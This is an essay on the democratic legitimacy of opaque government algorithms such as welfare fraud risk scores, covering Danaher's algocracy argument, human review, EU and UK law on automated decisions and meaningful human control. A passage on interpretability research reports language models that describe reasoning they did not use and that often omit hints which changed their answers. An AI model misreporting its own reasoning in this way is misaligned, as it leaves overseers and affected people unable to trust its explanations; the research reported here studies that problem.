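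*Transparency As Design Publicity* proposes a different standard, on which an agency explains what goal a system serves, how it measures success, and what evidence it has that the system succeeds. This would not be enough for the man with the score by Danaher's standard, but it is close to what voters need when they decide whether their government should use risk scores at all. A list of the factors in one man's case would be of little help to them. The first premise does not distinguish the man's needs from the voters'. It also treats participation and comprehension as the same thing, but a driver may fully understand a speeding fine she had no part in deciding, and a juror can take part in a trial without understanding much of the forensic evidence.

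The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues that a government can't call its software comprehensible just because somebody with enough time and money could learn to understand it. The people whom welfare software affects most often have the least time and money to learn. Most other voters have little reason to try, since one informed vote changes almost nothing and they don't expect the software to affect them.

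Chomanski does not conclude that governments should give up such software. He thinks voters may have little to lose from it, since they also know very little about how officials decide, and that we should look at whether it improves results. He would also weaken the first premise, so that a lack of comprehension counts somewhat, but not decisively, against a decision's legitimacy.

The weaker premise is better because it allows for degrees, as comprehension does, and lets a government show that an opaque system is worth having. But the argument from voters' ignorance is weaker than it seems. A man who has ignored benefits law all his life will want to understand it when he is refused benefits. Even if he never understood the procedure before, he needs to be able to find out how it works, at a price he can afford, when it is used against him.

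### Whether human officials are any clearer

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) make the best-known objection to demands of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They suspect that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. Nobody can inspect the neurons that lead a judge to her verdict. Her written reasons may be rationalisations, she may not know about her own biases, and appeal courts seldom overturn her view of whether a witness was honest.

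Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer (2010) reviewed research on sentencing and bail, and concluded that judges' stated reasons are not a reliable guide to what influenced them. In one of the studies, judges said that they considered a range of factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their bail decisions simply followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Young (2022) reports the view of Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people want algorithms explained partly because they wrongly believe they understand human decision-making.

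Zerilli and colleagues want automated decisions to come with explanations, but they deny that these must describe a system's internal workings. When a woman says that she stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, she explains her choice through a belief and a desire, without describing her brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the "intentional stance", as opposed to explaining a thing by its design or its physics. Software can offer comparable explanations, such as how much each factor counted or what would have changed the decision. An insurer might tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done less of her driving at night.

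Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but thinks their opacity is safer. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so we know roughly what can go wrong in them. Software varies widely, changes quickly, and may reach its goal in ways no person would. Hill's extreme example is the fear that a future AI would turn the universe into paper clips, and his more ordinary one is discrimination. A lawyer who suspects a caseworker of prejudice knows which prejudices to look for, but a model might penalise a combination of postcode, working hours and family size that nobody has thought of as a group. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a stricter standard for algorithms, but only in two kinds of situation.

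Hill may overstate how uniform people are. The Dutch grants officials who judged students by their cars and their sewing were hard to predict too. And if the danger is an unfamiliar kind of error, the natural response is to test the system on many cases, which would protect people without explaining individual decisions to them.

A written reason can also be useful when it isn't the true cause of the decision. Suppose a caseworker dislikes a man and refuses his claim, writing that "he is free only 16 hours a week". The reason is a rationalisation, but a court can still ask whether 16 hours is too few, and allow his claim if it isn't. The caseworker will also find it harder to approve the next person with 16 hours. A score of 82 with a list of weights can be used in these ways only if the listed factors are the kind that could justify a refusal, and moving house is not.

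Danaher wrote before this debate, but he considers the point that citizens have always deferred to experts whose reasoning they can't follow. He replies that this deference is a compromise, and that we should do without it if we could. That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the present as ideal, but it doesn't help much with the question of whether software makes matters worse. Zerilli and colleagues are right that this depends on which official and which software one compares.

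### Answering for a system one does not understand

Perhaps citizens don't have to understand the software, so long as an official with lawful authority can answer for the decision. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari consider what such an official would need. They start from the theory that an administrative decision is democratically legitimate only if it serves the lawmaker's ends, rests on reasons that fit those ends, and makes the reasons accessible to the public. They argue that a decision determined by machine learning fails this test because it results from statistical operations and not from such reasons. Legitimacy then depends largely on how far the software replaces a decision that used to rest on reasons, and on whether the institutions around it still supply them.

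On this view, an official can answer for a system she doesn't understand if she has a lawful reason for her decision that doesn't depend on it. For example, a caseworker might open a file because of a score of 82, find a forged payslip and stop the benefit. She can cite the payslip, so her decision is as comprehensible as any her predecessors made.

But she can't explain why she opened that file and not another, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, and 50 of the claims in each are wrong. Investigators use the scores to choose 400 claimants in the north and 100 in the south, but within each district the scores identify wrong claims no better than chance. On average the investigators will find 20 wrong claims in the north and 5 in the south. All 25 people lose their benefits for a good reason, yet northerners are four times as likely to be caught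 for the same conduct, and 380 of them were investigated for nothing, against 95 in the south. No one could tell this from any of the 25 decisions. An official has to answer for how the agency selects people as well as for what it then does to them.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar calls such systems "Automatic Authorities", meaning computational systems that someone uses to exercise power over us by determining what we may know, what we may have and what our options will be. A later version, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes explanation a duty to the political community as a whole. Reasonably competent members must be able to tell that those in power are exercising it legitimately and with proper authority, and they can't tell unless the powerful can explain how they decide, including the software they use. This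 fits the two districts better than Danaher's version does, because the northerner with the forged payslip understands his own case completely while the public lacks an explanation.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks that Danaher oversimplifies. He argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of obligations to the public. That seems right, since nobody minds that the random numbers in a fair lottery are inscrutable. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards for human government apply to them with less force. This might be true of a state run entirely by software, but in every system that governments actually use, an agency chose the software and still has the usual obligations.

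### What people need to know to plan their lives

Bram Vaassen objects to opacity on other grounds. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Grasping an explanation requires knowing what caused the outcome and how the outcome would change if the cause did. With the readable formula from earlier, the man who scored 82 can work out that he would have scored 52 if he had not moved house. If he knows only his score, he does not know what he could do about it.

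Vaassen imagines a program, GOV-1, that uses a questionnaire to select people for all government jobs. It is fair, the public trusts it, and no team of people or machines would choose better. Rejected applicants can have another system review their case. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants to work for the government can't tell whether to aim for high grades or spend a term abroad, or whether she was wrong to give up the student union for an extra mathematics course. She may arrange years of her life around a guess. Vaassen argues that this undermines her autonomy, meaning her ability to shape her life through her own plans, and may also reduce her responsibility for how things turn out.

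This argument avoids the dispute about double standards, because it applies equally to a secretive committee. It also suggests that an explanation should describe patterns that hold across many cases, not an effect that appears only for one rare type of applicant. The explanation needn't describe how the system works internally, since researchers can change one answer at a time and record how the result changes. Researchers using such methods may mistake a correlation for a cause. The methods also tend to identify the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, although what counts as small differs from person to person. Moving to another postcode may be easier than earning more for one family but harder for another.

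Vaassen accepts that openness has drawbacks. If everyone knew that GOV-1 rewards membership of a debating club, ambitious students would join without caring about debate, and membership would soon predict less. Students with money could also buy whatever the program rewards. Experts who must explain everything to laymen may drop good reasons that laymen can't follow. The first drawback is serious for benefit fraud, because fraudsters would be among the people most eager to learn how the score works.

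His argument complements Danaher's but can't replace it. Suppose the benefits office tells the man who cares for his mother that he would have qualified with four more free hours a week. He then knows which fact to change and by how much, which is all he needs for planning. But he still doesn't know why the state should make him choose between his mother and his rent, and a legitimate procedure would let him ask someone. The argument is also weaker where people can't change the facts that count against them, such as their age or a conviction twenty years ago, though even then they can at least stop making plans that will fail.

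### Whether software has to be opaque

The second premise is that algocratic systems limit participation and comprehension. Danaher admits that governments could in principle build systems that people can understand, but thinks secrecy, machine learning and the layering of software make this exceptionally hard.

Firms protect their programs as trade secrets, and agencies keep theirs secret so that people can't game them. Danaher concedes that legislatures could change the law, but expects powerful interests to resist. He is probably right, but governments still choose whether to accept secrecy. An agency that wants to disclose how a program works can write the right to do so into the contract before it buys.

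Layering is harder to undo. Teams of programmers build each new program on top of older ones, and the useful result comes from how they all interact. Someone might understand every link in the Dutch chain from payroll software to benefits and still need weeks to trace one wrong figure through it. Danaher claims only that this would take an individual a very long time, not that it is impossible. Large paper-based bureaucracies had the same problem, though a clerk could at least follow the files.

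The remaining case is machine learning, which has changed a lot since Danaher wrote in 2016. He reported that programmers often could not tell why their programs produced a result, and that making programs more interpretable seemed to involve trade-offs. For the sort of data that fills most government records, the trade-off can be small or absent. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) examined COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending and that may draw on 137 facts about a defendant. They found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted about as well, with both right about two-thirds of the time. An agency that buys an incomprehensible model for such a task may gain no accuracy by doing so.

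In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal steps one of the company's large language models took to produce its answers. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which the researchers could see it had not used. But their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

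Other Anthropic researchers, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to the questions, and when a hint changed the answer, one model mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and another 39 per cent. If an official sent a claimant such reasoning to explain why his claim was refused, it would often mislead them both. Late in 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models, towards methods whose usefulness it could test on practical problems.

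These models are old, and research on newer ones may do much better. Danaher's reply would still hold after a good deal of progress, because researchers who call a model interpretable often mean that people with the right training can interpret it, and he thinks that is insufficient for politics. If specialists could read every step in a language model, agencies could catch more errors and courts could hear better evidence, but the claimant would still depend on what the specialists told him.

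The second premise is therefore true of many systems but not of algocratic systems as such. Pupils and parents can understand New York's school match better than the procedure in which principals hid places. The threat to legitimacy is still real when it depends on what an agency buys and discloses, but it is no reason to object to a readable formula with three conditions.

### Whether the designers rule

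A sceptic may say that software doesn't rule anyone, because people decided what each system should do, and that the term "algocracy" only hides those people. Politicians ask for efficiency or less crime, and programmers turn the request into code. In the warehouse, Amazon's managers wanted faster turnover, and the workers have to live with the result.

Danaher grants that this looks right at first, but replies that a system can develop beyond its designers' understanding. He adds that even if they do understand it, rule by designers would be a form of epistocracy, and citizens would be no better able to follow or influence the designers' decisions.

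The first reply shows less than Danaher needs, because people can control something without understanding it. Officials who run a lottery for school places don't know who will win, but they decide who may enter, how many places there are and whether to hold the lottery. Likewise, nobody may know why the model gave one man a score of 82, but somebody decided to predict fraud rather than underpayment, to train the model on past investigations, and to investigate everyone who scores above 80. These choices strongly affect whom the state investigates.

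His second reply is better, though "epistocracy" is not quite the right word, because the designers need not have been chosen for their knowledge. Many have influence because their firm made the lowest bid, or because nobody else in the department wanted to choose the threshold. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, distinguishes people who generate data, people who can store it and people who know how to exploit it, and argues that the last group sets the rules for everyone. Danaher is still right that finding human beings behind the software doesn't make its decisions legitimate, because the claimant did not choose those people and can't question them.

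Algorithms don't hold power as the people do in a democracy, although the ending "-cracy" suggests it, because they want nothing and nobody can call them to account. "Algocracy" is still a sound word if we read it like "bureaucracy", as Danaher does in his definition. "Bureaucracy" comes from the French word for a desk or office, and it means government by means of offices, leaving open who controls them. An official who tells a claimant that the algorithm decided has explained how the agency reached its decision, but the claimant is still entitled to ask who chose the rule and who can change it.

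## Proposals to keep human understanding and control

If software that nobody can understand makes public decisions less legitimate, governments could stop using it. Morozov wants citizens to make the matter a political issue and sabotage the systems. Danaher calls this approach "resistance" and argues against it, though he is not much more hopeful about the alternatives.

### The case against resistance

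One of his doubts is practical, since devices that collect data are everywhere and people are so used to them that they hardly notice. But he is more concerned about what a society would give up. For example, tax agencies are often short of staff, and no official can spot every connection between separate sets of financial records. Software can search the records continuously and flag people to audit, and the extra revenue pays for public services. In some fields, statistical predictions have also proved more accurate than experts' predictions.

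Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated how large such gains could have been in New York City bail cases if a model had chosen which defendants to release. Misconduct after release, mainly failure to return to court, could have fallen by up to 25 per cent with no increase in the number of people jailed. Alternatively, the number in jail could have fallen by up to 42 per cent with no increase in misconduct. These figures come from a simulation, and the judges may have had aims other than preventing the misconduct the model predicted.

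Kleinberg and colleagues also found that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. This fits Zarsky's argument that automation can make procedures fairer as well as more accurate. Police and border officials may have biases they are unaware of, and a program that limits their discretion can protect minorities from those biases. Zarsky also suggests that some of the unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority, which could rely on human officials to favour it. This is a guess about motives, and it fits the Dutch cases poorly, since the groups that sued over SyRI were not defending a privileged majority.

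Danaher does not endorse Zarsky's argument, because designers can build their own biases into a program when they turn a task into code. A model can also learn bias from records. In the earlier example, each of two districts had 50 wrong claims out of 1,000, but investigators checked 400 claims in the north, finding 20 wrong, and only 100 in the south, finding 5 wrong. If developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 2 per cent in the north and 0.5 per cent in the south, so the model learns that northerners are four times as risky. If they train it only on checked claims, the rate is 5 per cent in both districts. This works because the investigators chose claims no better than chance within each district. Real investigators follow hunches, so the error rates among the claims they check can also be misleading.

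Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found a comparable fault in software that selected American patients for extra care. The software used a patient's predicted cost as a substitute for how ill she was. Black patients received lower scores than equally ill white patients because the health system spent less on them. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from about 18 to 47 per cent. The software discriminated, as Zarsky's critics would expect, but researchers could measure the effect and propose a better outcome to predict, which would be much harder to do for the private impressions of a thousand caseworkers.

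Danaher concludes that the loss of comprehension has to be weighed against such gains. This is an argument against dismantling algocratic systems in general, but a weaker one against refusing a particular system, since a city can stop using a fraud score and keep its tax software.

### Human review

Danaher prefers to look for ways to accommodate algocracy, keeping the software while preserving people's ability to take part. The first is to have a person review what the software does, with the power to override it. He cites the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who proposed that people targeted by a predictive system should be told so, get a hearing where they can examine the evidence and the system's logic, and be able to appeal to an impartial judge. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale made similar proposals for credit scores. They dismissed the fear that openness would help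 people game the system because they saw no credible evidence for it.

His first objection is that a reviewer can do little with a system that nobody can interpret. Legislatures could permit only interpretable systems, but that might sacrifice some of the benefits, and agencies that already depend on opaque software would find it hard to change. His second objection is that review replaces dependence on software with dependence on experts. Few citizens could examine a risk model themselves, and a judge would have to trust whoever explained it.

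The second objection overlooks that a reviewer needs less expertise if she can make the agency prove its case than if she has to find the fault herself. The judges in the SyRI case never understood the risk model, and they ruled against the state partly because it had not given them the means to check its claims.

### European law on automated decisions

European law already contained a limited form of human review when Danaher wrote. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them on matters such as creditworthiness or conduct at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by a law that included safeguards. The word "solely" made the right easy to avoid, since an agency could have someone sign each decision.

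The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the word "solely" but is no longer limited to software that evaluates people's characteristics, so it can cover a fixed program like the one with the 20-hour rule. It allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. If the decision is based on contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

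Governments mostly rely on the exception for decisions authorized by law, since they can pass such laws themselves. Dutch law lets agencies automate decisions needed for a legal duty or public task, provided they do not use profiling. This could cover the 20-hour program but not one that refused claims because of a risk score. Germany's general administrative procedure law permits a fully automatic decision only if another legal provision allows it and the decision leaves no discretion or room for judgment.

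The Court of Justice of the European Union has since made "solely" harder to exploit. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave it information about her. The agency told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have said that it only calculated the score, the lender could have said that a person made the decision, and the woman would have had no protection from either.

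This test concerns what people do with a score, so it is more useful than asking whether a person is formally involved in the decision. If caseworkers send 97 of every 100 claims that score above 80 to investigators, whatever the files contain, their agency can hardly deny that they draw strongly on the score. But the case was about a contract, so a court would have to extend the ruling to benefits. Article 22 also covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Stopping a man's payments because he scored 82 clearly has such an effect, but opening an investigation while he is still being paid may not.

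In February 2025 the court considered what people can find out about such decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result could be. For example, our claimant could be told that he would have scored 52 if he had not moved house. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

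This is close to the level of detail that Danaher thinks legitimacy requires, and it weakens his prediction that trade secrecy would stand in the way. But the right mainly concerns decisions covered by Article 22. If a caseworker really makes up her own mind, the GDPR may not require her agency to explain the score she looked at.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. The campaign group EDRi objected in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also have let companies claim that automation was necessary for a contract even where a person could have taken the same decision. Member states resisted part of this. The Council of the EU's April note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps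 the prohibition but moves the looser reading of "necessary" into a recital, a passage that guides interpretation.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until Parliament and the member states agree on a text, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

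### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time per file, so a caseworker could have all these powers but only two minutes to review each file.

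Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and that they think harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what part a high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if an official made the decision, so it covers some people whom the GDPR leaves out.

The high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A learned risk score for benefit claims would probably count. The program with the 20-hour rule probably would not, because it only executes rules that people wrote, and the Act does not generally treat such programs as AI.

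The duties for this category were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from these duties. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they already used comply. A claimant with a score of 82 may therefore wait years before the law requires his caseworker to have the powers in Article 14.

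### The change in British law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now moved away from it on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A restriction like the old one still applies to significant decisions based entirely or partly on "special category" data, which includes health data, according to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*. That restriction therefore matters a great deal for disability benefits but perhaps not at all for an ordinary unemployment claim.

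Under the new articles, an organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

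Requiring "meaningful" human involvement improves on asking whether a decision was "solely" automated, because a routine signature is no longer enough. But the new system relies more on people to object after a decision is made. Robodebt showed the weakness of this approach, as many recipients could not find old payslips or were too distressed to answer. A prohibition requires the agency to find a legal basis before it sends any letters.

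### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

The American scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms as the policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty software. An agency can answer every complaint about a risk score by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. If that decision is wrong, the caseworker gets the blame instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it.

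Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which governments first ask whether to use an algorithm at all. An agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could use the algorithm only if they approved.

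One reply is that his first criticism is too general. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores because they had heard the calls and could open the records. Their success doesn't undermine his proposal, since an agency with staff like these could produce the evidence he asks for. But it shows that a government should not abandon human review merely because it fails elsewhere.

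Other scholars have tried to specify when oversight works. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. A caseworker with two minutes per file lacks adequate access to the facts, even if her job description makes her responsible for oversight. Johann Laux, writing about the AI Act, thinks legislators should distrust overseers as they distrust other people with power, and suggests measures such as limited terms and collective decisions. He also distinguishes people who work with a system from those who check it from outside, which would make it harder for an agency to present a hurried caseworker as sufficient oversight.

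Human review also matters for a reason that has little to do with accuracy. The man who cares for his mother wants to tell someone why he can manage only 16 hours, and a state that lets him do so treats him with more respect. But this holds only if what he says can change the result. An agency could publish how often its reviewers overturn decisions. If they upheld all of 10,000 refusals, Green's suspicion would be hard to dismiss.

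His own proposal also has difficulties, because voters have little reason to study a risk model and a legislature may approve whatever the ministry recommends. Ministers and senior officials defended Robodebt, so political approval alone would not have stopped it. The demand for evidence beforehand might have, because a test on a few hundred people with irregular earnings would have exposed the errors caused by averaging.

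### Better brains and more cameras

Danaher's other three accommodations are meant to strengthen citizens so that they need not rely on a reviewer. He had earlier proposed "epistemic enhancement", which means using drugs, implants or other biomedical means to improve people's ability to acquire knowledge. Such treatments might also reduce implicit bias, so that people could take part in decisions without losing the fairness that Zarsky hoped automation would bring.

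He came to think that enhancement would not solve the problem, because even if everybody reached the highest level of present human ability, nobody could follow a program that compares billions of items. Enhancement might help citizens match experts, but not the software. He therefore suggested combining it with review. The law would allow only systems that the ablest people can understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to their level. This would require effective treatments available to all and a large programme of public education.

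The treatments do not exist yet. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of stimulants in healthy adults and found small benefits from two drugs and none overall from a third. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people such drugs and asked them to solve complicated problems about which items to pack. The drugs made people try harder but lowered the quality of their effort. Brain implants have mainly helped paralysed people to communicate or control a computer, which does not help anyone understand a benefits system.

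Citizens might instead watch the authorities, which the engineer Steve Mann calls "sousveillance", or watching from below. He argued that people with wearable cameras could support their claims to bureaucrats with documentary evidence, and that freedom of information laws would let them obtain the officials' internal rules. Danaher replies that a camera only collects data. It can show how an official behaved, but not why a model produced a particular score.

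Events since then mostly support him. Google stopped selling its camera glasses, but nearly everyone now has a camera on their phone. In 2020 a teenager's video of George Floyd's death contradicted the first account from the Minneapolis police, who had described a medical incident. Bystanders cannot film how a risk score is calculated, but in 2023 journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained and examined the model Rotterdam had used to rank people on welfare for investigation. It used 315 pieces of information about each person. By changing these and recalculating the score, the reporters found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could make someone look riskier.

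This was monitoring from below, but it depended on documents from the city and on reporters who could run the model. As Panagopoulou points out, few people have the skills, resources or time to use even open databases. The practical version of Mann's idea is therefore to give journalists, researchers and campaign groups a right of access.

### A personal AI assistant

The last accommodation would give each citizen software that explains the algorithms used to govern them. Danaher thought this could happen soon, and people can now use their phones to ask a language model about an official letter. His more speculative version would merge human minds with computers. He doubts that this is feasible, or that the individual whose participation matters would survive the merger.

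Supporters of such partnerships often cited chess. Computers began to beat the best human players in the late 1990s, but Danaher reported that teams of humans and computers played better than either alone. He still drew a pessimistic lesson from chess. Top players often made poor partners because they were too inclined to overrule the program. If success requires people to defer to the program, a partnership may only make them more passive.

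The claim about human-computer teams is now out of date. In 2017 the program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, without losing a game in a 100-game match. Programs have improved much since. In correspondence chess, where players may consult a program for days before each move, most games between leading players end in draws, which suggests that human partners seldom add enough to win. This evidence is indirect, because organisers rarely match such teams against the best programs alone.

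Research on other tasks supports the same conclusion. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the system and to hurt where the system was better.

Contesting a benefits decision differs from chess, however, in that the claimant has information that the software lacks. A language model could explain to the man what "available for work" means, prompt him for details of his week, and draft an appeal arguing that 16 hours should be enough. He might otherwise have given up. He also chooses the assistant and can consult a second one, whereas he has no choice about the agency's model.

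Assistants can also mislead people. The American company DoNotPay began with a chatbot for contesting parking fines and later advertised a "robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Judges in several countries have caught people citing cases that a language model had invented. Newer models write much better appeals, but a claimant who cannot judge a legal argument still has to trust the ones they write.

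Danaher foresaw that people would depend on companies for their assistants, since most cannot build their own. He also considers the theory that a person's mind can extend into her tools, as when an email archive serves as her memory. On that view, an assistant's understanding might count as its user's. He replies that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, which people do not get by reading an answer off a calculator.

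Assistants are also limited because the government has the data. Even an excellent assistant cannot tell the man why he scored 82 without access to the model or the records of earlier claimants. It can help him much more with the 20-hour rule, which he can read and dispute. Today's assistants therefore make people less dependent on lawyers and officials for help with rules and letters, though people come to depend to some extent on the assistant. They do not make an opaque score clearer unless the law makes the agency disclose how the score works.

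### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approached the problem by focusing on the system. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Many people agreed that humans should keep such control over these weapons, but few defined it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which a person controls her action if it comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons.

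They set two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system, including the people and organisations in it, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. The second, *tracing*, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and how it may affect the world. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Neither condition requires someone to approve every decision, and having someone only press a button may not meet either condition.

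The readable version of the benefits score does not, on its own, track the reasons that matter, such as whether the man reported his income correctly and whether he is entitled to the money. It uses only whether he moved house and whether his income varies. If he sends in payslips that match his claim exactly, his score stays at 82 because the formula has no field for them.

The office as a whole might still do so. The outcome has responded to the right reason if a caseworker opens the file, sees the payslips and pays him, but not if she refers every claim that scores above 80. The agency could test this by giving caseworkers 50 files with a score of 82, half of which contain payslips that settle the doubt. If they refer 24 of the 25 files in each half, their review adds nothing to the formula.

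The tracing condition easily fails in an ordinary office. The caseworker knows what a stopped payment does to a man whose rent is due, but not how reliable the score is. The developer may know the score's error rate but never have met a claimant, and the manager who chose 80 as the threshold may know neither the error rate nor the effect on claimants. No one person has all the necessary understanding. The agency could correct this by putting one senior official in charge who knows how often the score is wrong and for whom, knows what follows from a referral, and can withdraw the model. She would not need to follow every calculation, so even a model with several hundred fields can meet the condition.

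The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about which reasons are relevant. Robodebt responded quite well to ministers' wish to recover money, but badly to the law and to what recipients had earned. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so they can say that Robodebt failed. But an account of control cannot settle whether caring for a sick mother should count in the man's favour. The legislature must decide that, and the courts must interpret its wording when it is vague.

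The two conditions partly address van den Hoven's 1998 worry that officials who depend on systems they cannot check would not be responsible for the harm they cause. If the agency meets the tracing condition, someone is answerable even when the caseworker is not. This also develops his idea of meta-task responsibility, because the person in charge has to put the right conditions in place before any claim arrives.

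An agency can meet the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control without restoring the caseworker's autonomy. It could satisfy tracing through its senior official while the caseworker still accepted scores without knowing the reasons for them. It could satisfy tracking without her if a better program compared the payslips itself. Her autonomy depends on whether she has the file, the time to read it and the authority to disagree, and neither condition requires the agency to give her these.
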